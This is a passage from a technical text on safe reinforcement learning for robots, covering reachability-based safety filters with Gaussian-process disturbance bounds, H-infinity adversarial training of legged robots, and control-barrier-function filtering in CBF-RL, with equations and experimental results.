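where $v$ is now the upward speed, $u$ is the thrust command between 0 and 1, and $x$ consists of altitude and vertical speed. They measured the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale. The term $d(x)$ covers all the forces that the model leaves out. Because cameras tracked the vehicle, the computer could compare its actual acceleration with the model's prediction, and each difference was a measurement of $d$ at the state just visited.

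To extend these measurements to unvisited states, the teams used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the values of $d$ at any collection of states as jointly normal, with a covariance that falls as the states move apart:

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\left(-\tfrac12(x-x')^\top L^{-1}(x-x')\right)$$

The matrix $L$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with altitude and with speed. Let $X$ be the visited states, $\hat d$ the measured disturbances, $K$ the matrix of covariances among the visited states and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the measurement noise. The estimate at a new state and its variance are then

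$$\bar d(x)=k(x,X)(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\hat d,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k(X,x).$$

Fisac and colleagues used the 95% interval $\bar d(x)\pm1.96\,\sigma(x)$ as the disturbance bound at each state.

Suppose $\sigma_f=1$ m/s², the measurement noise is 0.1 m/s², and the vehicle measures a disturbance of −0.8 m/s². At that state, the bound narrows from ±1.96 m/s² to between −0.99 and −0.60 m/s². At a state whose correlation with the first is 0.5, the bound runs from −2.10 to 1.30 m/s², only slightly narrower than before. The safe set can therefore grow only at or near states the vehicle has visited.

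After each batch of data, the computer refitted the Gaussian process, evaluated the bound at every grid point and solved the game again. It stored the new value function and fallback policy in a lookup table, which the filter could read almost instantly.

The 95% guarantee applies to each state separately, so the probability that the bound holds at all states together can be much lower. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a bound that covers the whole set at once, without needing a model such as the thrust equation. In a simulated system with two state variables and 100 measurements, 99% confidence over the solver's grid required a bound of 5.3 standard deviations, whereas about 3 would have been enough for a single state. The computed safe set still covered 71% of the true one. This guarantee assumes noise-free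 data and dynamics that follow the chosen Gaussian process.

### When the data contradict the model

Solving the game takes seconds or longer, and a vehicle may detect in the meantime that its bound is wrong. Both teams handled this by using a property that a plain win-or-lose analysis would not reveal. For any level $\alpha\ge0$, the states with $V(x)\ge\alpha$ form a safe set. The vehicle's path is continuous, so the vehicle can leave such a set only by crossing its edge, where $V(x)=\alpha$. If the bound is right everywhere on that edge, the fallback policy can keep the vehicle inside, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere.

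In the example of the descending drone, suppose the downdraught is stronger than assumed, but only in the last metre above the floor. A filter that intervenes at $V=0$ could then let the drone crash, while one that intervenes at $V=1$ keeps it at least a metre up, where the assumption is true.

Nobody knows in advance which level is good enough, so Akametalu and colleagues set it from measured disturbances. They gave each disturbance a score of 1 at the centre of the predicted interval, 0 at the edge and below 0 outside. When the score fell to 0.1 or less, the filter raised its threshold from zero to the value of the current state, and then kept the vehicle at or above that level. Until the computer had produced a new model, the threshold could rise but not fall.

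They tested this on a quadrotor with a 60-second altitude command that deliberately went outside the permitted range of 0.5 to 2.8 m. The first run used a conservative bound and had no incidents. The Gaussian process fitted to its data then gave a safe set that was too large. Five seconds into the second run, a disturbance near the edge of its interval triggered the first of several contractions of this set. The vehicle stayed inside the contracted set, and the next computed set was between the earlier two in size.

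A further test started with a bound ten times too narrow. Without the check on the measurements, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With the check, it withdrew to the state it computed to be safest and stayed there until it had a better model. The initial model was deliberately extreme. The theorem did not cover this case because the bound was wrong from the start.

Fisac and colleagues replaced the score with a probability. The filter uses new measurements to update the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound. The fallback policy takes over when this probability drops below a threshold and returns control once the probability recovers. Ideally the filter would compute the probability that the bound holds along an entire level, but existing numerical methods could do this for only about 25 points at a time. The flights therefore used the local check, which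 shows only that the fallback policy will probably not lower the safety value at the current state.

### Learning to fly from nothing

The policy in these flights was a linear rule rather than a deep network. It turned errors in altitude and speed into thrust, with separate weights for climbing and descending, and a policy gradient algorithm adjusted those weights. The filter would have worked the same way with a neural network.

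In the first flight, all the weights began at zero, the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m were off limits, and the fallback policy allowed for disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The quadrotor had to alternate between altitudes of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. It started in mid-air, and the untrained policy let it drop. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor came to a hover just above the floor. After about 40 seconds, the policy could make it climb towards its target. By 60 seconds, it was roughly following the commanded altitude, and the filter intervened only during the fast descents.

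The second flight began with hand-tuned weights, and the computer updated the safe set during the flight. After 10 seconds of data, it took about 2 seconds to compute a new set, which was too large. The vehicle soon measured disturbances near the edge of the bound, and the filter repeatedly stopped it from approaching the ground. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first, and the filter no longer intervened because of lost confidence.

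The last experiment tested a lighter quadrotor in wind, with a bound of 2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, the team switched on a fan on the ground that blew sideways and slightly upwards at the vehicle. The controllers that kept the quadrotor level had to work harder, which disturbed its vertical motion, especially near the floor. With a fixed safe set and no check on the measurements, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly, because the robust guarantee's assumptions did not cover the fan. With the check, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the vehicle out of the windy region for the rest of the flight. The experiment used one vehicle and shows a single trajectory for each condition, but the comparison isolates what the check contributed.

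### Chatter at the boundary

The first flight also exposed a weakness of switching. Near the floor, the untrained policy kept steering out of the safe set, and the filter kept taking over to push the vehicle back in. This rapid alternation, called chatter, made the motion erratic and slowed learning. The policy gradient algorithm learns from the results of its own commands, but much of the time the vehicle was carrying out the filter's commands instead.

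Akametalu and colleagues had already tried a remedy, which was to make the learner aware of the boundary. They added the term

$$-\gamma\log\big(V(x)-V_L\big)$$

to the cost that the learner minimises, where $V_L$ is the filter's current threshold and $\gamma$ is a small weight. The term grows without limit as the vehicle nears the boundary and has little effect far inside. On a simulated cart-pole with a track one metre long, the learner that used this term triggered the filter less often and mastered the swing-up sooner. The filter itself still switched abruptly, and later designs correct the action gradually instead.

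### The price of a grid

The quadrotor's safe set took 2 seconds to compute because the model had only two state variables. Akametalu and colleagues also modelled the delay of the rotors, which adds a third. A full description of a quadrotor needs 12, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, which limits exact solutions to about six. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, cite a computation with four variables that took three days. The Gaussian process requires additional computation, which grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data takes eight times as much computation.

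Leaving variables out has consequences too. The fan pushed the quadrotor sideways, and the vertical model could register this only as an unexplained force.

Shih and colleagues criticise another simplification, the assumption that the disturbance does not depend on the robot's action. A quadrotor that picks up a load gains less acceleration from each unit of thrust, so the model's error grows with the thrust. Such effects are common in robot arms. Shih and colleagues' method, which they tested only in simulation, avoids the grid. It trains a fallback policy for a range of masses and other physical properties, then simulates that policy during operation, using the current estimates of those properties.

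### Updating the safe set in unfamiliar places

As a robot explores a new place, newly seen obstacles change the margin and changes in the wind alter the disturbance bound. Strictly speaking, either change requires solving the game again.

One way to handle wind is to quickly estimate only the current force instead of mapping the disturbance over all states. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) checks 250,000 candidate wind forces in parallel against the latest motion of a small Crazyflie drone. It kept the drone clear of an obstacle even when a swinging payload changed the force continuously.

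Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, also treat wind as varying from place to place, but do the heavy computation before the flight. A moving drone experiences this variation over distance as a change over time. If the disturbance changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre and the drone flies at no more than 2 m/s, the disturbance can change by at most 1 m/s² every second. They train neural networks to approximate the value function for a range of such rates, and in flight the filter selects among them based on the measured wind and its rate of change. The method also needs a region where the drone can remain even in the strongest expected wind, such as open sky above a city. It was considerably safer than existing methods in simulation and on a real quadcopter, but a learned value function lacks the safety guarantee of an exact one.

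*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) deals with newly discovered obstacles. Its neural networks compute a safety function from the robot's current view of its surroundings, fast enough to use at every control step. Since $V(x)$ can never exceed the margin $g(x)$, the network learns only a non-negative amount to subtract from the measured distance to the obstacles. The predicted safe set therefore never overlaps a detected obstacle, even when the network makes errors. But if the network subtracts too little, the robot can still approach an obstacle too fast to stop. In tests on ground and aerial robots, this method avoided collisions better than rules based on distance alone. The first versions learned from exact solutions computed on a grid, which limited them to simple robot models. A later version replaces the grid with a search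 over extreme control inputs and handles up to 13 state variables.

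## Robustness trained into the policy: legged robots and adversarial forces

The filters described so far act after the task policy has chosen an action. A policy can also learn to withstand disturbances without a filter correcting its actions during operation. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a quadruped this way in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*. While the robot learned to walk in simulation, a second network learned to push it where it was least stable. The rule that balances the two networks comes from H-infinity control, a branch of robust control that limits how strongly a system amplifies disturbances.

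### Random forces

Most learned walking controllers get their robustness from random variation of the simulated physics, known as domain randomization. Training maximises the return averaged over all the random draws of friction, masses, motor strengths and pushes:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[J(\theta,p)\big]$$

Here $p$ stands for the physical conditions of one rollout. The method needs no opponent, but it trains the policy for average conditions under a distribution that the designer guessed.

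Random pushes also seldom hit a robot's weak point. Suppose a robot is vulnerable only to pushes within 10° of one horizontal direction and in the top tenth of the force range. About one random push in 180 qualifies, and it must also come at a vulnerable moment in the stride. Making the pushes stronger does not help. Long and colleagues report that random forces usually range up to 30 N, and that training collapsed when they set the limit to 100 N from the start. Raising the limit gradually prevented the collapse, but the policy was still less robust than one trained against a learned opponent.

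### A bound on the ratio of error to disturbance

H-infinity control does not fix a set of disturbances in advance. It limits the ratio between the error and the disturbance that caused it. Let $z_k$ collect everything that should stay small, such as the deviation from the target and the control effort. Starting from rest, the controller must satisfy

$$\frac{\sum_k \|z_k\|^2}{\sum_k \|d_k\|^2}<\beta^2$$

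for every disturbance sequence other than zero whose sum of squares is finite. Engineers call these sums energies. The square root of the largest possible ratio is the system's gain, or H-infinity norm, and $\beta$ is the limit on it.

A system with a single state variable shows how this works. Its numbers come from Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*:

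$$x_{k+1}=2.7\,x_k-0.45\,u_k+0.15\,d_k,\qquad u_k=\kappa x_k,\qquad z_k=(x_k,u_k)$$

Without control, a deviation grows 2.7-fold at every step. With $\kappa=4.6$, it shrinks to 0.63 of its size at every step, so the undisturbed system is stable. Under a constant push of 1, however, the state settles at $0.15/(1-0.63)=0.41$ and the control at 1.86, which makes the error 1.91. No disturbance causes a larger long-run error relative to its size, so the gain is 1.91. The table compares the gains for other values of $\kappa$ with a limit of $\beta=1.44$.

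| $\kappa$ | Deviation after one step | Gain | Below 1.44? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.63 | 1.91 | no |
| 5.20 | 0.36 | 1.24 | yes |
| 5.50 | 0.23 | 1.08 | yes |
| 6.0 | 0 | 0.91 | yes |
| 6.6 | −0.27 | 1.37 | yes |

The value 5.20 gives the classical linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimises the total of $x^2+u^2$ when there is no adversary. The gain is lowest at 6.0, where the controller uses more effort to cancel each deviation in one step. Above 6.0 it overcorrects, and a push that alternates in direction does the most harm. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) treats LQR and H-infinity control as the two extremes of one problem, in which part of the disturbance is random and part is adversarial.

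Moving both sums to one side turns the bound into a zero-sum game:

$$\min_u\max_d\ \sum_k\left(\|z_k\|^2-\beta^2\|d_k\|^2\right)$$

In this game, the disturbance's score rises with the error and falls by $\beta^2$, here 2.07, for each unit of squared force. Against $\kappa=4.6$, a constant push of 1 eventually gains 3.64 per step from the error, a net gain of 1.57 per step that continues indefinitely. Against $\kappa=5.50$, the same push gains only 1.17 per step, which is a net loss. The bound holds when no disturbance can achieve a positive total score if the system starts from rest. The controller's equilibrium strategy is $\kappa=5.50$.

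The bound also covers errors in the model. If the real robot is heavier than the model, the extra mass acts like a disturbance that depends on the robot's own motion. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the model error's gain from $z$ to $d$ is below the reciprocal of the controller's gain. This limit is $1/1.08=0.92$ for $\kappa=5.50$ and only 0.52 for $\kappa=4.6$.

### From a pendulum to simulated walkers

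Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000) brought this game into trial-and-error learning by adding a third component, a disturber, to the actor and critic. The actor receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of $\beta^2\|d\|^2$ for withstanding the disturbance $d$, while the disturber is trained to minimise the total. For a pendulum balancing near upright, the learned policy came close to the known exact H-infinity solution.

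They then trained a controller to swing up a pendulum that weighed 1 kg and had a friction coefficient of 0.01. The controller still succeeded when the mass was raised to 3 kg and the coefficient to 0.3, where a standard learner failed. On the original pendulum, however, it needed more swings than the standard learner. Two years later, Morimoto and Atkeson (2002) used a similar worst-case criterion in *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* to make a simulated biped walk under disturbances that made conventional controllers fail.

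Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to deep networks. Their algorithm alternates between training the robot's policy for some iterations with the adversary fixed and training the adversary with the policy fixed. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. This reward includes no penalty for using force, but the designer limits how much force the adversary can apply and chooses where. On a simulated two-legged walker, for example, it applied forces to both feet.

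They trained 50 policies with different random seeds for each of five simulated tasks. Even without disturbances, the adversarially trained policies scored higher on average in four tasks, and the fifth, a simple pendulum, was easy for both methods. The best policies from each method differed less. Adversarial training raised the top score by 7% on a running robot and 8% on the walker, and lowered it by about 1% on a swimmer and a one-legged hopper. The benefit was larger when the team changed the mass or friction, or trained a new adversary against each finished policy. In these tests, the adversarially trained policies generally lost less of their reward.

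The learned pushes were often harder to counter than random ones. When the pendulum's cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to stay beneath it. The cart could have countered an opposite push more easily, by slowing down.

### When the two players destabilise each other

In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar showed that this alternating scheme can fail even on the one-variable system above. Here the adversary applies $d_k=q\,x_k$ and learns $q$, while the controller learns $\kappa$. Both use the score of the H-infinity game, with $\beta=1.44$.

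Training starts from the stable pair $\kappa=4.6$ and $q=0$. Because this controller violates the bound, increasing $q$ always helps the adversary. Once $q$ passes 2.47, the state grows without limit, leaving no finite score to learn from.

A controller that satisfies the bound does not solve the problem by itself. Starting from $\kappa=6.6$, the adversary settles at $q=-2.56$, which amplifies the controller's overcorrection. The controller then trains against this fixed opponent. The score for each step is now

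$$x^2+u^2-2.07\,(2.56\,x)^2\approx u^2-12.6\,x^2,$$

so the controller benefits from a large deviation, because the adversary pays so much for its response. It therefore reduces $\kappa$. Below 3.78 the system would be unstable even without a disturbance, and the updates continue past that point.

The remedy is to start from a controller that satisfies the H-infinity bound, which here means a $\kappa$ between 4.95 and 6.66, and to let the adversary find its best response before each small update of the controller. The controller then never trains for long against an outdated adversary. Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that under these conditions every updated controller satisfies the bound and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. To find a suitable start, they take any stable controller and adjust it to lower its gain. When they started from $\kappa = 4.6$, this adjustment was enough to make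 even a simpler scheme converge, in which the controller and adversary take turns making one update each.

The proof covers only linear systems with quadratic costs, but training neural networks presents similar difficulties in practice. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning to upset it is easier than learning to control it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still lists instability and poor convergence among the method's main problems.

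### The bound in a quadruped's training

Long and colleagues use the H-infinity ratio to keep the opponent in check. At each step, their disturber network observes the robot and chooses a three-dimensional force of at most 100 N. The cost $c$ is the difference between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot received, so it rises when the robot fails to follow its commanded velocity. The disturber maximises

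$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k\big(c_k-\beta\|d_k\|\big)\right],$$

which makes a strong push worthwhile only if it does enough harm. The walking policy learns with PPO under the additional constraint

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\|d_k\|-c_k\big]>0.$$

A multiplier $\lambda$ adds this constraint to the PPO objective. It grows when the policy violates the constraint, so the updates give more weight to resisting pushes. Once the constraint holds, $\lambda$ shrinks, which gives relatively more weight to the other rewards, such as those for smooth motion.

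Their theorem gives a condition under which the long-run average cost stays below the allowance $\beta\|d\|$. At each step, the cost minus the allowance must be less than the expected fall in the critic's estimate of future cost. These falls add up to at most the initial estimate, so the bound on the average excess cost shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

This is much weaker than an H-infinity guarantee. The theorem covers only the disturber that the policy trained against, whereas the H-infinity bound covers every disturbance. The allowance also grows with the force instead of its square. After each iteration, the algorithm moves $\beta$ a tenth of the way towards the ratio it has just measured, so the final value results from training and is not a specification that the designer set.

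The evidence for the method is experimental. In simulation, the policy followed its commands better than the baselines under continuous pushes, sudden extreme pushes and deliberate attacks, including forces of 150 N, 50% stronger than any in training. The team also tested the method on two Unitree quadrupeds, an Aliengo and an A1, and trained the A1 to walk on its hind legs. In videos from Long and colleagues, a standing robot withstands a hit from a 5 kg ball, and a walking one recovers after an adult kicks it or drags its leg on a staircase. The videos don't measure how often the robot falls.

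### Newer opponents and alternatives

Later work has made the attacker more selective. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, argue that a policy under constant attack becomes overcautious instead of fixing its weaknesses. They penalize the attacker for each step on which it interferes, so it learns to wait until the policy is vulnerable. It distorts the robot's observations and motor commands instead of pushing the body. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way crossed difficult terrain and reproduced agile whole-body movements.

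In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) return to squared force, training both players on the ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance. An adversary that increases its squared force by 10% therefore benefits only if the cost rises by more than 10%. On a simulated double pendulum, the method had the lowest cost at every force level, including one beyond the training range. The advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. Lee and Lee state that training on this ratio gives no formal H-infinity guarantee.

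Other recent methods use no opponent. *ADAPT* (2026) estimates the external force on a G1 from a physical model of its body and passes the estimate to the policy. This helped the robot hold its commanded velocity under external forces and handle disturbances unlike those in training, such as uneven loads in its two hands, but the estimate lags behind sudden pushes. *CMR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid's network to damp errors in its observations over time, and bounds how much such errors can reduce the return if the damping holds.

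Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, start from a model-based controller that can already trot. Their policy only adjusts the controller's references, such as footholds and gait timing. After training with pushes from six directions, the combination survived an average of 77% of simulated disturbance tests, compared with 50% for the model-based controller alone. Adjusting the footholds contributed most. The robots and tests differ too much across these studies to show which method tolerates the most disturbance.

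### Tolerance without a check on each action

A policy trained against disturbances tolerates more of them, but it does not check whether a particular action avoids a particular failure. Long and colleagues' score measures how well the robot follows commands. If a push moves the robot 20 cm sideways and it recovers its stride at once, the penalty is small, even if the push left it at the edge of a platform.

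In the walking task, the rewards for following commands add up to at most 1.5 per step, so even a robot lying on its back has a cost of at most 1.5 per step. If the robot has a cost of 0.3 on 98% of steps and lies on the ground for the other 2%, its average cost is about 0.32, which satisfies an allowance of 0.4. A budget on average cost has the same weakness. ISAACS and MAGICS, by contrast, train the adversary only to cause failure.

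A learned adversary can also test a finished policy. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) describes attackers that made trained quadruped controllers fall. A controller was then trained further on these attacks to make it more robust, and a new attacker with a wider choice of force directions tried to make it fall. Such tests can prove that a policy is vulnerable but not that it is safe, even if every attack fails.

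### Projecting actions onto a stable set

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, do check every action, though for stability and not for a specified failure. They begin with a linear model and a bound on its error, and compute a robust linear controller together with a Lyapunov function $\ell(x)=x^\top Px$. This function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. An action is acceptable if it makes $\ell$ shrink at a required rate $\alpha$ under every disturbance $w$ within the bound:

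$$\mathcal C(x)=\{u:\ \dot\ell(x)\le-\alpha\,\ell(x)\ \text{ for all admissible } w\}$$

The last layer of the policy replaces the network's output with the nearest action in this set. For the system $\dot x=x+u+w$ with $|w|\le0.5|x|$ and $\alpha=1$, the condition at $x=1$ is $u\le-2$. The layer leaves a proposed action of −3 unchanged and replaces −1.5 with −2. The set is never empty, because it always contains the linear controller's action. The projection is differentiable, so PPO can train the network through it. The policy is stable from the first update.

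The table gives the losses (lower is better) in two of their simulations, under ordinary conditions and under a disturbance chosen to do the most harm.

| Method | Quadrotor, ordinary | Quadrotor, adversarial | Power grid, ordinary | Power grid, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 7.7 | 137.6 | 0.61 | unstable |
| Pinto and colleagues' method | 12.2 | 63.1 | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| Robust linear controller | 13.8 | 64.8 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
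| PPO with projection | 8.3 | 26.5 | 0.61 | 8.91 |

On the quadrotor, the projected policy performed almost as well as plain PPO without an attack and much better under attack. On the small power grid, it remained stable under attack, but its loss was nine times that of the linear controller, since the stability guarantee does not limit the loss. On two randomly generated systems, Pinto and colleagues' method became unstable under attack, while the projected policies did not.

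*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) applies the projection during training, alternating reinforcement learning with a step that moves the network's parameters into a set guaranteed to be robustly stable. The trained controller's individual actions therefore need no correction.

Donti and colleagues' condition can also keep a robot away from failures. Because $\ell$ always shrinks, the robot cannot leave a region of the form $\ell(x)\le s$, so any such region that contains no failures is a safe set. They used these regions to keep the cart-pole and the quadrotor where the linear model's error bound was valid. But the regions are always ellipsoids around the target state and may cover only a small part of the maximal safe set. The method also needs a linear model with a known error bound.

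## A humanoid trained behind barrier functions

Donti and colleagues' projection confines the robot to an ellipsoid around its target. A control barrier function is less restrictive, because it lets the robot go anywhere in a safe set, provided that it approaches the edge more slowly the closer it gets. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), from Aaron Ames's group at the California Institute of Technology, used barrier functions to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. They filtered the policy's actions while it learned in simulation, then ran the trained policy on the robot without the filter.

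### The nearest safe action

A barrier function $h(x)$ is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. In every state of the set, the robot must have an available action that satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and the designer chooses the decay rate $\alpha>0$. Deep inside the set, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, where $h=0$, it may not fall at all. A robot that always obeys the condition has $h(t)\ge e^{-\alpha t}h(0)$, so it never leaves the set.

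Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall and its controller sets its speed directly. Let $h$ be the distance to the wall, with a decay rate of 0.5 per second. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot h=-v$, and the condition becomes $v\le0.5\cdot2=1$ m/s. A filter therefore cuts a command of 3 m/s to 1 m/s. The limit shrinks in proportion to the distance, to 0.5 m/s at 1 m, so the robot never reaches the wall. A switching filter would let the robot travel at 3 m/s until the last moment and then stop it abruptly.

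For robots with more complicated motion, designers usually write the model as $\dot x=f(x)+B(x)u$, in which the action enters linearly. By the chain rule, $\dot h=\nabla h^\top(f+Bu)$ is then linear in the action too. The filter looks for the permitted action closest to the one the task policy proposed:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{task}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+B(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

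This is a quadratic program. It minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints, including those from motor limits, and a computer can solve it at every control step.

With a single constraint and no motor limits, the solution is a formula. Write the constraint as $a^\top u\ge b$. The permitted actions fill one side of a plane, and the shortest way from a forbidden action to that plane runs along $a$. Substituting $u=u_{\text{task}}+\lambda a$ into $a^\top u=b$ gives $\lambda$, and so

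$$u_{\text{safe}}=u_{\text{task}}+\frac{\max(0,\ b-a^\top u_{\text{task}})}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

For the robot at the wall, $a=-1$ and $b=-1$. The command of 3 gives $a^\top u_{\text{task}}=-3$, which is 2 less than $b$, so the formula subtracts 2 from the command. If the robot is also moving along the wall, the filter does not change that part of the motion.

A robust barrier function has to satisfy the condition under the worst disturbance in $D$. When $d$ adds directly to the motion, this means

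$$\nabla h^\top(f+Bu)+\min_{d\in D}\nabla h^\top d\ \ge-\alpha\,h.$$

If a disturbance can push the robot towards the wall at up to 0.2 m/s, the filter allows a commanded approach speed of only 0.8 m/s when the robot is 2 m from the wall. At 0.4 m it allows no approach, and at shorter distances it makes the robot back away.

### Letting the learner know about its filter

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) puts such a filter around an ordinary reinforcement learner and, as in the quadrotor experiments, uses a Gaussian process to learn the errors of a crude model. At each discrete time step, the filter requires $h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\eta)h(x_k)$ for every model error within about two standard deviations of the estimate. If the motors are too weak to achieve this, the program allows a shortfall $\epsilon$ but penalizes it heavily,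 so that it always returns the least bad action. As long as the shortfall never exceeds $\epsilon_{\max}$, the robot stays in the slightly larger set where $h\ge-\epsilon_{\max}/\eta$.

As with the quadrotor, the filter often overrode the commands of the policy that Cheng and colleagues were trying to improve. They therefore trained another network to reproduce the sum of all past corrections and added its output to each command the policy proposed. The next policy then started from the robot's corrected behavior, and the quadratic program only had to make the remaining corrections.

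They tested this on a simulated pendulum, using a model whose mass and length were both 40% too large. The filtered learners kept the pendulum within 1 radian of upright throughout training, and by the end the filter no longer intervened. Two standard algorithms without a filter went far outside this range. In a second simulation, the learner drove the fourth of five cars in congested traffic, and the filter enforced a gap of 2 m. Almost every trial without the filter ended in a collision, but no trial with it did, even when the algorithm never learned to drive well.

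Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, made the robust filter a differentiable layer, so that the learner can compute how a change in its proposal would change the executed action. When the filter in the formula above intervenes, that derivative is

$$\frac{\partial u_{\text{safe}}}{\partial u_{\text{task}}}=I-\frac{aa^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

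If the policy commands 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, raising the speed towards the wall to 3.1 m/s doesn't change the executed action, so the derivative in that direction is zero. A change in the speed along the wall changes the executed action by the same amount. The layer thus enforces a barrier condition in the same way that Donti and colleagues' projection enforces a stability condition.

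The zero derivative gives the learner no reason to stop proposing 3 m/s. A similar problem arises when the learner treats the filter as part of its environment. In Kushwaha and Biron (2026), *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, four of ten cart-pole runs never learned the task. In one stalled run, the filter had mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, so the critic gave all those proposals almost the same value. The team then penalised each proposal by the squared size of its correction, and all four runs recovered.

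### CBF-RL step by step

These methods keep the filter running after training. Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid this on a humanoid, where computing power is limited and noisy sensors make the estimated state unreliable. Their policy therefore has to learn to stay safe by itself. At each step of a simulated rollout:

1. The policy proposes the next position of the robot, or of one of its parts. Dividing the change in position by the length of the step gives a proposed velocity.
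2. The closed-form filter replaces this velocity with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition.
3. The simulator carries out the corrected motion.
4. The algorithm adds a barrier term, computed from the original proposal, to the task reward.
5. PPO updates the policy from the collected steps.

The formula saves time because the simulator runs 4,096 robots in parallel and would otherwise have to solve a quadratic program for each robot at every step.

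Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, a later project that trained a G1 to carry heavy loads, write the barrier term, apart from its scaling, as

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\big(a^\top u_{\text{task}}-b,\ 0\big)+\exp\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{safe}}-u_{\text{task}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1.$$

The first part measures how far the proposal violates the condition. The rest falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction grows. For the robot 2 m from the wall, with $\sigma=0.5$, a command of 3 m/s scores −3, a command of 1.2 m/s scores −0.35, and any command up to 1 m/s scores 0. This term gives the learner information whenever the robot approaches too fast, long before an impact, whereas a collision penalty does so only when the robot hits something.

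The barrier condition concerns an instantaneous rate of change, but a simulator moves in steps of length $\Delta t$. To connect the two, Yang and colleagues consider a point whose velocity $v$ the controller sets directly. Over one step,

$$h(x+\Delta t\,v)=h(x)+\Delta t\,\nabla h(x)^\top v+R,$$

where the remainder $R$ comes from the curvature of $h$. The filter ensures that $\nabla h^\top v\ge-\alpha h$, so each step multiplies $h$ by at least $1-\alpha\Delta t$, minus an error of at most $|R|$. If $\mu(\Delta t)$ is the largest such error, adding up the errors as a geometric series gives

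$$h(x_k)\ge(1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,h(x_0)-\frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\Delta t}.$$

The remainder shrinks faster than the step, so the last term vanishes as $\Delta t$ goes to zero.

The remainder is zero for a flat wall, but it matters when a robot circles at 1 m/s along the inside edge of a round area 2 m in radius, because each step is a short straight line that ends slightly further out than it started. With $\alpha=0.5$ and the G1's time step of 0.005 s, the robot settles about 2.5 mm outside the area. With a time step of 0.1 s, it would settle about 5 cm outside.

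The theorem requires a smooth barrier function. In the team's navigation task, $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which is not smooth where two of them are equally near, so strictly speaking the proof does not cover that task.

### What the policy learns from the filter and from the reward

In that task, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained policies with the filter, the barrier reward, both, or neither, and tested each in 1,000 new environments. They then repeated the experiment with random noise added to the robot's motion, using a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded.

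| Used in training | Filter on | Filter off | Filter on, with noise | Filter off, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% | 96.7% | 36.8% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% | not tested | 87.6% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% | not tested | 55.0% |

A policy trained with the filter alone performs worse when the filter is removed than a policy trained without one. As with a correcting shield, training did little to discourage the policy from proposing unsafe actions.

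When the filter is removed after training, most of the remaining safety comes from the reward. Without noise, training with the filter improved the unfiltered result by only eight runs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. With noise, the gain was 41 runs in 1,000, which is less likely to be chance. The filter's clearer benefit came during training, when it prevented violations and helped the policy learn faster.

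Removing the filter from the policy trained with both raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. This is a large effect for a single formula, although on a real robot the formula also needs a reliable estimate of the distance to each obstacle.

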